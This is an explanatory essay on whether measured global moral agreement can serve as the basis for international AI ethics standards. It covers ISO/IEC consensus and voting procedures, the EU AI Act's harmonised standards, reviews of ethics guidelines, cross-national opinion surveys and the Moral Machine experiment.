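# Global Moral Consensus as a Basis for International AI Ethics Standards

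## What AI ethics standards are and what their authors mean by consensus

An AI ethics standard is a document that gives rules or guidance for building and using artificial intelligence responsibly, and that a recognised standards body has agreed through a set procedure of drafting, comment and vote. These bodies also publish standards for food safety, medical equipment and electrical goods. Their work on AI deals with bias, transparency and the effects of software on people's lives, which raise partly moral questions.

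Someone has to decide whose moral views go into AI ethics standards. One proposal is to measure what the world's people agree on about AI and write that into international standards. Researchers already collect the evidence by surveying the public in many countries and counting which principles recur in published guidelines. The proposal is attractive because no single culture would impose its views on the rest. It also fits how standards bodies describe their work. In procedures it has since replaced, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) stated the aim that each of its standards "represents a worldwide consensus".

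The word "consensus" causes confusion because the consensus a standards committee looks for is different from the agreement a survey finds. The first depends on the committee's procedure and who took part in it, while the second depends on how people answered questions, so a rule can have either one without the other.

### Guidelines, standards, laws and treaties

An ethics guideline is a statement of moral principles issued by a government, company or international organisation, usually without any test of compliance. One example is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which does not legally bind any government. For that reason, the news site AlgeriaTech groups it with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

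An international standard is more practical, though scholars disagree about what counts as one. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi note that some writers include almost any rule from an expert body, even a business consortium. They use the definition in Guide 2, a terminology document from ISO and its sister body IEC, which defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, "for common and repeated use". Its aim is "the optimum degree of order in a given context", and the definition does not mention ethics. One AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023 that sets out how an organisation can run a management system for its AI work.

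The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds the people and companies under it, and it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it binds those that ratify it. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), a month after the EU ratified it.

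Four organisations write most of the standards discussed here. ISO is a non-governmental body whose members are 170 national standards bodies. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology and brings together close to 170 countries. ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls "practitioner-driven". IEEE's AI standards include IEEE 7003-2024, on handling bias.

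ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies, with 40 projects published and 61 under way. These committees now treat values as part of their work. In the Seoul Statement of December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU committed to bringing "socio-technical dimensions" into their standards and to deepening their understanding of how standards and human rights interact, according to the summary in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

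### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC work from a common rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The 2026 edition from ISO/IEC (2026) takes a standard through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, or one of a few other eligible parties, proposes a project. The committee's participating members, or P-members, normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and at least five of those in favour must also promise experts (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members).
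2. **Working draft.** A working group writes the text and carries on until its experts reach consensus. National bodies appoint most of the experts, who nevertheless act in a personal capacity and don't speak for their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** Members comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges when the P-members have reached consensus. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough.
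4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, get 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final draft.** The national bodies vote once more, over six weeks and with the same two thresholds. The committee can skip this step if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
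6. **Publication.** The central office publishes the standard within six weeks.

A project that doesn't reach the final-draft step within 36 months lapses unless the committee gets a single extension of up to a year. A committee that can't agree in time may publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that serves as an interim version while members keep seeking agreement.

Under the quarter rule at steps 4 and 5, opposition from countries that never joined the committee can defeat a draft that meets the two-thirds rule. Suppose 45 P-members vote on a draft and split 34 to 11. That is 76% in favour and 24% against, so the draft would pass on their votes alone. If 15 national bodies from outside the committee also vote and split 10 to 5, the total is 16 votes against out of 60, or 27%, and the draft fails.

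Abstentions don't count towards either threshold, and a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with comments "of a technical nature". If the comments aren't clearly technical, a committee officer contacts the national body, and an unresolved dispute goes to the technical management board. This is a sensible way to filter out protest votes on a standard for plugs, but it is more awkward for a standard on ethics, because a country that objects to a draft only on moral grounds has to recast its objection as a technical one for its vote to count.

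### Five things that go by the name of consensus

Guide 2 also contains the procedural definition of consensus that chairs must apply at the committee stage. Consensus means "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the "concerned interests", and the process must include an attempt to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

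Whether a committee has reached consensus depends mainly on whether there is "sustained opposition", a term ISO/IEC now define. An objector must state the view at a minuted meeting and maintain it, the view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed, and an important part of the concerned interests must hold it. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether the objectors are important enough. If they are, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the dispute. If it fails, it can record the objection and proceed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors can appeal. The concept does not apply to the later ballots, which are decided by vote counts alone. A finished ISO standard can therefore be labelled a consensus standard even if nearly a quarter of the votes were cast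 against it.

Four other kinds of agreement share the name.

Reviewers of ethics guidelines find similar wording across dozens of documents, which all endorse fairness, for example. But the reviewers are counting documents, and two documents can use the same word even when their authors want different things.

Pollsters find majority opinion. Their unit is the person, and the result depends on whom they ask and how they weight the answers.

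Diplomats reach agreement among governments, in a treaty or a joint declaration. ISO is non-governmental, and its voting members are national standards bodies, whose positions need not match those of their countries' foreign ministries. The two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse because both are recorded by country.

Unanimity, finally, means that nobody dissents at all. It is the strictest of the five, and a single objector defeats it.

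In the two ISO tests, the chair weighs interests, such as manufacturers or patients, and the ballot counts the votes of national bodies, some of which have far more means to take part than others. Neither test counts individuals, so a finding that 80% of the world's adults favour some rule has no formal place in either. Under present rules, such a finding could at most persuade the people who apply the tests.

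A hypothetical case shows how the tests can give different results. A committee is drafting a standard for companion chatbots in care homes. One draft rule requires the chatbot to inform a resident's relatives whenever the resident mentions feeling ill. A survey in 45 countries finds 64% of respondents in favour, with majorities in 28 of the countries. All 45 national bodies are P-members, nobody else votes, and each votes with the majority in its country. The result is 28 to 17, or 62% in favour and 38% against, so the rule misses both thresholds. The governments of the same countries have signed a declaration on dignified care for older people, but it contains nothing about relatives. Nearly all published guidelines endorse both privacy and wellbeing, so they don't settle the question either.

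The committee then tries a different rule, which requires the manufacturer to document what the chatbot passes on and to whom, and to test that it behaves as documented. The committee approves this rule by 41 votes to 4.

| Test | "Tell the family" | "Write it down" |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording in published principles | No verdict: privacy and wellbeing pull apart | Passes, if "accountability" counts as a match |
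| Majority opinion in the survey | Passes, with 64% | Unknown: the pollsters didn't ask |
| Agreement among governments | None on this point | None on this point |
| ISO/IEC ballot | Fails, 28 to 17 | Passes, 41 to 4 |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |

The public's preferred rule fails, and a rule that no member of the public was asked about becomes the standard. Suppose residents' associations had objected to "write it down" at every meeting because it lets a company document a practice they regard as spying. The draft could still have gone to the ballot, whether the chair judged them too small a part of the concerned interests or took them seriously, failed to win them over and moved on.

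### Outcome rules and process rules

"Tell the family" is an outcome rule, which sets what the system must do. "Write it down" is a process rule, which sets what developers must consider, document or test and leaves the moral choice open. The difference matters for the proposal because the two kinds of rule need different amounts of agreement. A national body that accepts the first has to choose between family duty and a resident's privacy. It can accept the second whichever it favors, and different countries may do so for different moral reasons, a pattern the philosopher John Rawls called overlapping consensus.

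Several of the best-known AI standards set rules for processes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing an AI system's impacts. The first European standard written for the AI Act also sets process rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for a quality management system, which include control over a product's life cycle and documentation.

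The difficulty of defining fairness is one reason to prefer process rules. Roberts and Ziosi point out that what counts as fair treatment is contested and depends on context, that discrimination law varies widely between jurisdictions, and that no universal formula would make a language model fair. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 accordingly covers sources of bias, statistical measures of it, and methods for treating it. Developers who use the specification must still decide which measure of fairness should take priority when two conflict. Countries with different moral views can readily accept process rules because the rules leave this choice to whoever builds the system, which may be what people in the survey wanted to prevent.

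### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

If standards were only advice, their moral content would matter less. Several mechanisms give them force.

The most direct way to make a standard legally binding is for a legislature to name it in a statute. Roberts and Ziosi describe this practice as widespread, since it saves regulators from writing complex specifications themselves.

At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised" standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to it also meets the matching requirements of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product falls short. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance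 another way, at its own expense and risk.

Delays to these standards contributed to the EU's decision to postpone part of its AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), in its update of 21 October 2026, records that the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products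 that already have their own EU safety rules. The lawmakers cited both the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

EN 18286 gained its legal effect when the Commission cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026. A week later, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the EU AI Act.

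European bodies can adopt ISO standards in full, and they prefer to build on international work, but worldwide backing doesn't guarantee that a standard will be adopted. The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard instead.

Market pressure can also lead companies to follow standards. An auditor can certify that a company meets a standard, and the company can show the certificate to customers. A large public or private buyer can require the certificate in its contracts, so every supplier that wants the business has to meet the standard. So far this pressure is weaker in AI than in other industries. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported low uptake of international AI standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001. The two researchers add that companies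 in every sector use the same general-purpose models, so no single group of buyers has much leverage over the developers.

The last mechanism is trade law. Under Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, when members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) write technical regulations and relevant international standards exist, they "shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis". Consensus also has legal weight, because the WTO committee that oversees the agreement lists "impartiality and consensus" among six principles for deciding whether a standard is international.

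Governments may depart from the standard if it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective. The text annexed to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists examples of such objectives, including national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. Public morals are not listed, but the list is open-ended, so a government could still argue for departing from an AI ethics standard on moral grounds. Roberts and Ziosi observe that in practice the exceptions are broad and national rules diverge anyway. The agreement applies to products and not to services, so it covers an AI-driven medical device more clearly than a chatbot on a website.

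## How far the world agrees on AI ethics

Evidence of global agreement on AI ethics comes from published guidelines and public surveys. Many of the guidelines endorse the same few principles, which suggests broad agreement but may not prove it.

### What published guidelines have in common

In one of the first large counts, from 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena recorded which ethical principles were mentioned in 84 documents on AI ethics. They found 11. Transparency appeared in 86% of the documents, justice in 81%, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 71% each, and privacy in 56%. The sample included no Latin American countries.

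Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, tried to fill such gaps by reviewing 200 documents from 37 countries. They combined two public collections, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more. Each team member read a share of the documents and noted the principles in each, along with who wrote it, where and when. One member then checked all the work. The team merged principles that seemed to express the same idea. A principle kept its own category only if it came up more than ten times and couldn't fit into another category without changing that category's meaning. This left 17 categories.

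Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability again ranked near the top, along with a category for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which 78% of the documents mentioned. The top five were the same in Europe and North America. In the Asian documents, doing good and avoiding harm came fifth at 74% and accountability sixth at 70%, a difference of about one document, since the sample included only about two dozen from Asia.

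Western Europe and North America produced 132 of the 200 documents, or 66%. The United Kingdom alone produced 24, against seven for all of Latin America and one each for India and the whole of Africa. Language explains part of this, because the team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. The focus on AI guidelines rather than laws explains some more. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection and privacy laws, so those governments have taken positions on some of these questions, but either not in AI guidelines or not in places the team searched.

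Most of the collection also predates the widespread use of chatbots, since institutions published 129 of the 200 documents between 2017 and 2019. Truthfulness was among the least-mentioned principles, and in 2023 the team thought generative AI had already made much of the guidelines' content outdated.

### Why shared words are weak evidence of shared morality

These counts of documents are a poor guide to what the world's people agree on, which is the proposed basis for the standards. They still matter, because companies, governments and campaigners on several continents chose to write about the same few concerns. A committee that left privacy out of an AI ethics standard would have to justify the omission.

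The public didn't write these guidelines; governments and private companies each produced 24% of them, and the emphasis varies with the type of author. Governments mention transparency most often (in 89.5% of their documents), companies mention reliability (87.5%), and civil-society groups mention fairness (88.2%). Labour rights are among the least-mentioned principles overall, yet losing jobs to AI is one of the most common worries in polls. If the guidelines reflected public morality, we would expect them to give the subject more attention.

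The counts also depend on how broadly reviewers define their categories, since a broader category takes in more documents. One of the 17 categories combines freedom, autonomy, democratic values and "technological sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to supply its own technology. A document that defends a patient's right to refuse a machine's decision and one that calls for a national chip industry would therefore be counted as agreeing.

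The results for a single principle, such as privacy, can vary widely between reviews. Jobin and her co-authors found privacy in 56% of their documents. Thilo Hagendorff, who picked 21 prominent guidelines, found it in 77%, and Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found it in 97% of their 36 documents. In the collection of 200, 137 documents (about 69%) describe it. The figures differ because the reviewers chose different documents and sorted them differently. The reviews are also not fully independent, since some guidelines, such as one from the telecoms company Telefónica, appear in more than one of them.

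Endorsing a principle also commits an institution to very little. Of the 200 documents, 98% contain only non-binding guidance, and 2% offer practical tools for carrying it out. A company can endorse two principles, such as privacy and wellbeing in the care-home example, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. Guidelines can also use the same word for different principles, as fairness means giving everyone opportunities in one and not doing unjust harm in another.

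The reviews give a committee a reasonable list of topics to cover, but learning what people think about those topics requires asking them.

### Feelings, moral judgements and policy preferences

A person can dread riding in a driverless car (a feeling), think it acceptable for other people to ride in one (a moral judgement), and want the government to keep such cars away from schools (a policy preference). People drafting an ethics standard need to know about moral judgements and policy preferences, but most polls measure feelings.

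In other polls, people predict AI's effects, such as whether it will reduce the number of jobs. These forecasts are not moral views either, because someone who expects AI to eliminate dull work may be looking forward to it.

Four projects supply most of the recent numbers.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration in which research institutes ask people in many countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, October 2026) reports results from 29 countries, based on about 42,000 adults' answers to each question. The ISSP asked how worried people were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. It also asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. The researchers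 counted scores of 0 to 3 as "uncomfortable".

The American research organisation Pew Research Center covered 37 countries in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). The report, published in September, compares high- and middle-income countries.

Gallup, working with Microsoft, is polling people in more than 140 countries about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published in September, reports on the first 37 countries.

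The Global Dialogues are online consultations run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). They reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*.

The table shows some of their results side by side. Each median is the middle country's figure when all the countries are ranked.

| What people answered | Kind of answer | Result |
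|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI and other machines will take over many jobs | Feeling | About 60% on average (ISSP) |
| Uncomfortable riding in a driverless car | Feeling | 57% on average (ISSP) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Feeling | Median 37% (Pew) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in my country | Forecast | Median 46% (Pew) |
| AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | Moral judgement | 54% (Global Dialogues) |
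| AI romantic partners are acceptable | Moral judgement | 17% (Global Dialogues) |

### What people feel and expect

Worry about jobs is common in every country the ISSP surveyed. About 43% of adults are worried in Finland, which is near the bottom, compared with about 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines. But answers depend heavily on the use in question, so a single figure for "attitudes to AI" would hide the variation. Japanese and South Korean respondents are consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Americans worry more than average about jobs and driverless cars but are close to average on surgery.

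In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, the most common answer was that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Australians and South Koreans were the most pessimistic, with 76% of each expecting fewer jobs. Nigerians split almost evenly, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer.

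People who expect AI to reduce jobs outnumber those who expect it to create them almost everywhere, but they are often not a majority, so it would be a stretch to say that the world agrees. In the median country, fewer than half expect job losses, 13% expect little difference, 9% expect more jobs and a quarter don't know.

Gallup's results are more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outweigh negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, and that in 25 of them most adults who have heard of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. Positive feelings do not outweigh negative ones in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also rank near the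 top for worry, and that this "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". That is hard to reconcile with the ISSP, in which the Philippines showed the most concern on all three questions. Diego-Rosell also suggested that stress in people's lives may affect their answers about AI. If so, part of what Gallup measured in Palestine has little to do with AI, and Gallup cannot tell how large that part is.

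### Direct questions about what is acceptable

The Global Dialogues come closer to measuring moral judgement, because some of their questions ask what is acceptable. In the two questions shown in the table, a slim majority accepts AI companions for lonely people, but only 17% accept AI romantic partners. Just 11% would personally consider such a relationship, so some people apparently accept for others what they would not choose for themselves, a difference that questions about comfort or worry miss.

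Slightly more than half of the respondents would disagree with a standard that treated companion chatbots as plainly wrong, but a very large minority would disagree with one that treated them as plainly fine. The public looks much less divided on romance, although people who find something unacceptable may still not want a rule against it.

CIP's participants may not represent the world's population. CIP calls them "a representative sample of the globe" but doesn't explain in its summary how it found them. They took part through an online interface that uses AI to run the discussion, which excludes people without a decent internet connection and gives people who dislike talking to software little reason to join. The answers suggest that the sample overrepresents AI users. Among participants, 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas in the median country of Gallup's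 poll, 19% of adults have never heard of AI tools. People who already confide in chatbots are probably more relaxed about AI companions than other people are, so the true worldwide figure may well be below 54%.

Weighting can correct for some of this, for instance by counting older participants more heavily if too few took part. But it can't account for the opinions of people who are offline unless they think like online people of the same age, sex and country.

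The sample is also small for each country. Six thousand people across 70 countries is an average of about 86 per country for the whole series. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The Global Dialogues therefore provide some evidence about their participants as a group, but very little about how the views of Kenyans or Peruvians differ from everyone else's.

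### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

Bautista and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the total variance in people's answers that lies between countries rather than within them. It is 0% if every country has the same mix of answers and 100% if people within each country all agree and only the countries differ. On the three ISSP questions, it was about 5 to 7%.

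It is tempting to conclude that countries hardly differ and that the world therefore agrees. Neither part of this follows.

If 50% of people in one country and 70% in another of equal size are worried about jobs, the overall figure is 60%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion saying yes, so the total variance here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country's figure is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The difference between the countries therefore accounts for only 0.01 ÷ 0.24, or about 4%, of the total variance, although a newspaper would report a gap of 20 percentage points as big. For that share to reach 50% with the same overall figure, the two countries' figures would have to be about 25% and 95%.

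In this example, two people picked at random from the same country will disagree 46% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people from different countries. Nationality makes little difference because people from the same country already disagree so much.

The ISSP researchers used a logistic model, which gives a similar picture on a different scale. It works with log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and treats each country's log-odds as an overall level plus a deviation of its own. The deviations follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The variance among individuals has a fixed value on this scale, π²/3, or about 3.29. The between-country share is then:

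σ² ÷ (σ² + 3.29)

Suppose the share is 6% and the typical country has 60% of people worried. The steps are:

1. Solving for the variance gives σ² = 0.06 × 3.29 ÷ 0.94 = 0.21, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.46.
2. A proportion of 60% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.
3. One standard deviation lower is −0.05, which converts back to 49%.
4. One standard deviation higher is 0.86, which converts back to 70%.

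About two-thirds of countries should fall between 49% and 70%. At two standard deviations, the range is 37% to 79%. The 39-point gap between Finland and the Philippines on the jobs question is therefore compatible with a between-country share of 6%.

These gaps matter to an organisation whose members vote by country. In the model, support is 60% in the typical country but below 50% in about 19% of countries. If the question had been about a draft rule and every national body had voted with the majority of its public, about 19% of votes would have been against the rule, not far below the quarter that defeats a draft at ISO.

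The between-country share also doesn't measure how much people agree overall. It would be zero if 95% of people in every country favoured a rule, when the world would be close to a consensus, and also if 50% did, when the world would be as divided as possible. In the ISSP, about 60% of people were worried about jobs, which is much closer to an even split than to a consensus.

The low share does establish that most of the disagreement is among people who live in the same country. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find a global consensus in the data, and equally for anyone who speaks of "the Japanese view" or "the Western view" of AI as if a whole society held it, or for a national body that has to cast a single vote on behalf of a divided public.

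Even so, 5 to 7% is probably too low. Of the 29 countries, 19 are European and only one is African, while China, Latin America and the Arab world are missing. A more varied set of countries would probably differ more. Careless answers also lower the figure, because a respondent who misreads a question or picks a number at random adds to the variation within a country. All three ISSP questions measure worry or comfort, and countries might differ much more, or much less, on whether something is right.

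### How wording, translation, sampling and date change the result

Pew and Gallup published their 37-country results within a week of each other, and the headlines seem contradictory. According to TechSpot, Israel is the only country in Pew's survey where more people are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones almost everywhere.

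Much of the difference comes from the wording, because Pew makes people compare their feelings. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes respondents more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across the 37 countries, a median of 41% chose "equally".

Gallup tested a similar question and dropped it. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK, who were asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. Many refused to choose, and one woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry. Someone who is happy about AI but even more worried about it therefore counts as concerned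 in Pew's survey, but as both happy and worried in Gallup's.

Mixed feelings are common in other polls too. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% said both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise found excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide, often in the same people.

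Gallup also asks its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI. At the median awareness level of 81%, about 62% of those people must share an opinion to form a majority of all adults, so some of the "majorities" in Gallup's results may be minorities of the whole population.

Survey results from the Philippines show how the question asked can affect the answer. The ISSP found that 82% of Filipinos were worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs, but when Pew asked for a prediction about the number of jobs, the most common answer there was "not sure". Both results can be right, because people often worry about things they can't predict.

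Gallup asked only whether people trust AI to give accurate information. Diego-Rosell pointed out to Gault that trust could also mean believing that AI is safe, fair or respectful of privacy. For example, a person might trust a chatbot's facts and still object to what its maker does with the conversation.

Translation adds another difficulty, because "AI" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. In Gallup's test interviews, people mostly took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the general word. An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup settled on one that lists common uses and names particular tools, with different examples for different countries. This probably makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may be judging different products. The ISSP's wording is broader still, because it mentions machines and computer programmes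 alongside AI. Moral words such as "fair" or "acceptable" are likely to be even harder to translate consistently than "AI".

Online surveys make public opinion look more settled than it is when they leave out people who are more likely to be unsure. In many of the middle-income countries in the 2026 survey, people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to expect job losses, largely because more of them were unsure. Phone and face-to-face surveys can include people who would never join an online panel. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reached 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in some countries and face to face in others.

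ISSP institutes interviewed people between late 2022 and early 2026, so some apparent differences between countries may be due to when people were interviewed. In the United States, the proportion expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by seven percentage points in two years. ISO allows a project 36 months before its final draft, which is long enough for the survey that inspired the project to go out of date.

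### Where agreement is broad and where it is shallow

Agreement can be broad, meaning that most countries lean the same way, without being deep. Deep agreement would mean large majorities that persist when questions are reworded and when people have to give something up.

In 34 of 37 countries, the most common expectation is that AI will lead to job losses, but usually less than a majority holds this view and many people are undecided. Many institutions use the same vocabulary of principles, but a count of documents can't show how deep their agreement goes. Disapproval of AI romantic partners looks both widespread and strong, though the evidence comes from a single series of online consultations. People are evenly or almost evenly split on whether AI companions for lonely people are acceptable.

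Low familiarity with AI is another reason to doubt the depth of public opinion. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of only 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, and 47% had heard a little. Opinions formed on so little information may change quickly once an AI product arrives in someone's workplace or family. People who know little about a technology can still have sound moral views about it, though, and Gallup's interviewers met non-users who gave thoughtful answers.

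The evidence is thinnest on policy preferences. In the same 2025 survey, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. That is useful to know before giving authority to an international body, but it concerns who should make the rules, not what they should be. Of the results above, only a Global Dialogues question about discouraging children's emotional attachment to AI shows whether people would support a particular rule.

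A better survey would show people a draft rule, explain its drawbacks and whom it protects, and ask whether they would accept it for everyone, including those who disagree. It would need proper samples in every country whose national body votes, and at least one alternative rule, since people may accept a rule only until they see a better one. The most famous attempt to have the public choose between moral options for a machine is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash.

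## The Moral Machine survey and the standard on driverless-car ethics

The Moral Machine is one of the closest attempts to measure the world's moral views for the purpose of writing rules. It opened in June 2016 as a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and by December 2017 visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million choices on it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* and suggested that these findings could help develop "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics".

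### How the survey worked

A visitor to the site sees pictures of two possible outcomes of the same accident. In one example, a driverless car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. They can't answer that the car should choose at random or ignore who these people are.

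The software assembled the groups from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person and a dog, and varied nine factors. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested six of the factors, with two dilemmas each for the potential victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In those 12, the software also randomised the remaining three factors: which group the car would spare if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

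The randomisation matters because a single choice is hard to interpret. Someone who spares a boy and lets an old man die may care about age, or may have noticed that the old man was jaywalking. Over millions of choices the other features even out, so the researchers can isolate the effect of age. They report it as an average marginal component effect, which is the probability of sparing characters with one attribute minus the probability of sparing those with the opposite attribute, averaged over the scene's other features.

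For age, the effect is 0.49 in favour of the young. In a direct contest between a younger and an older group, exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

- *P*(young) − *P*(old) = 0.49
- *P*(young) + *P*(old) = 1

Adding the two lines gives 2*P*(young) = 1.49, so *P*(young) is about 0.745. Visitors spared the young in about three-quarters of the contests.

That is a proportion of choices, not of people. The effect size would be the same if a quarter of visitors always protected the old, or if nearly everyone did so now and then, when the young people were jaywalking or outnumbered. A standards committee would want to know which, because the first would be a moral disagreement and the second only a sign that people weigh several things at once.

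*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column below converts each effect in the same way, treating every row as a direct contest.

| Visitors tended to spare | Effect | Approximate share of contests |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| The young over the old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
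| People of higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| The fit over the less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

The bottom four rows are not far from an even split. With 35 million choices in the analysis, the margin of error is close to zero, so the researchers can be sure that the preference for women exists, but it is weak. Even in the contests between people and pets, which show the strongest preference, visitors spared the pets about a fifth of the time. This suggests either that some visitors were playing around or that other features of the scene mattered more to them than species.

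Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men, for example, also spared women more often than they spared men, though by a smaller margin than women did. Awad and colleagues concluded that differences between individuals were "not essential information for policymakers". That conclusion seems hasty, because even if every group leans the same way, a quarter of the choices in each can go against the majority, and a rule would also bind the people who made those choices.

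### Three clusters of countries

The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the nine effects for each country on a common scale and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles. It produced three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with a history of French influence.

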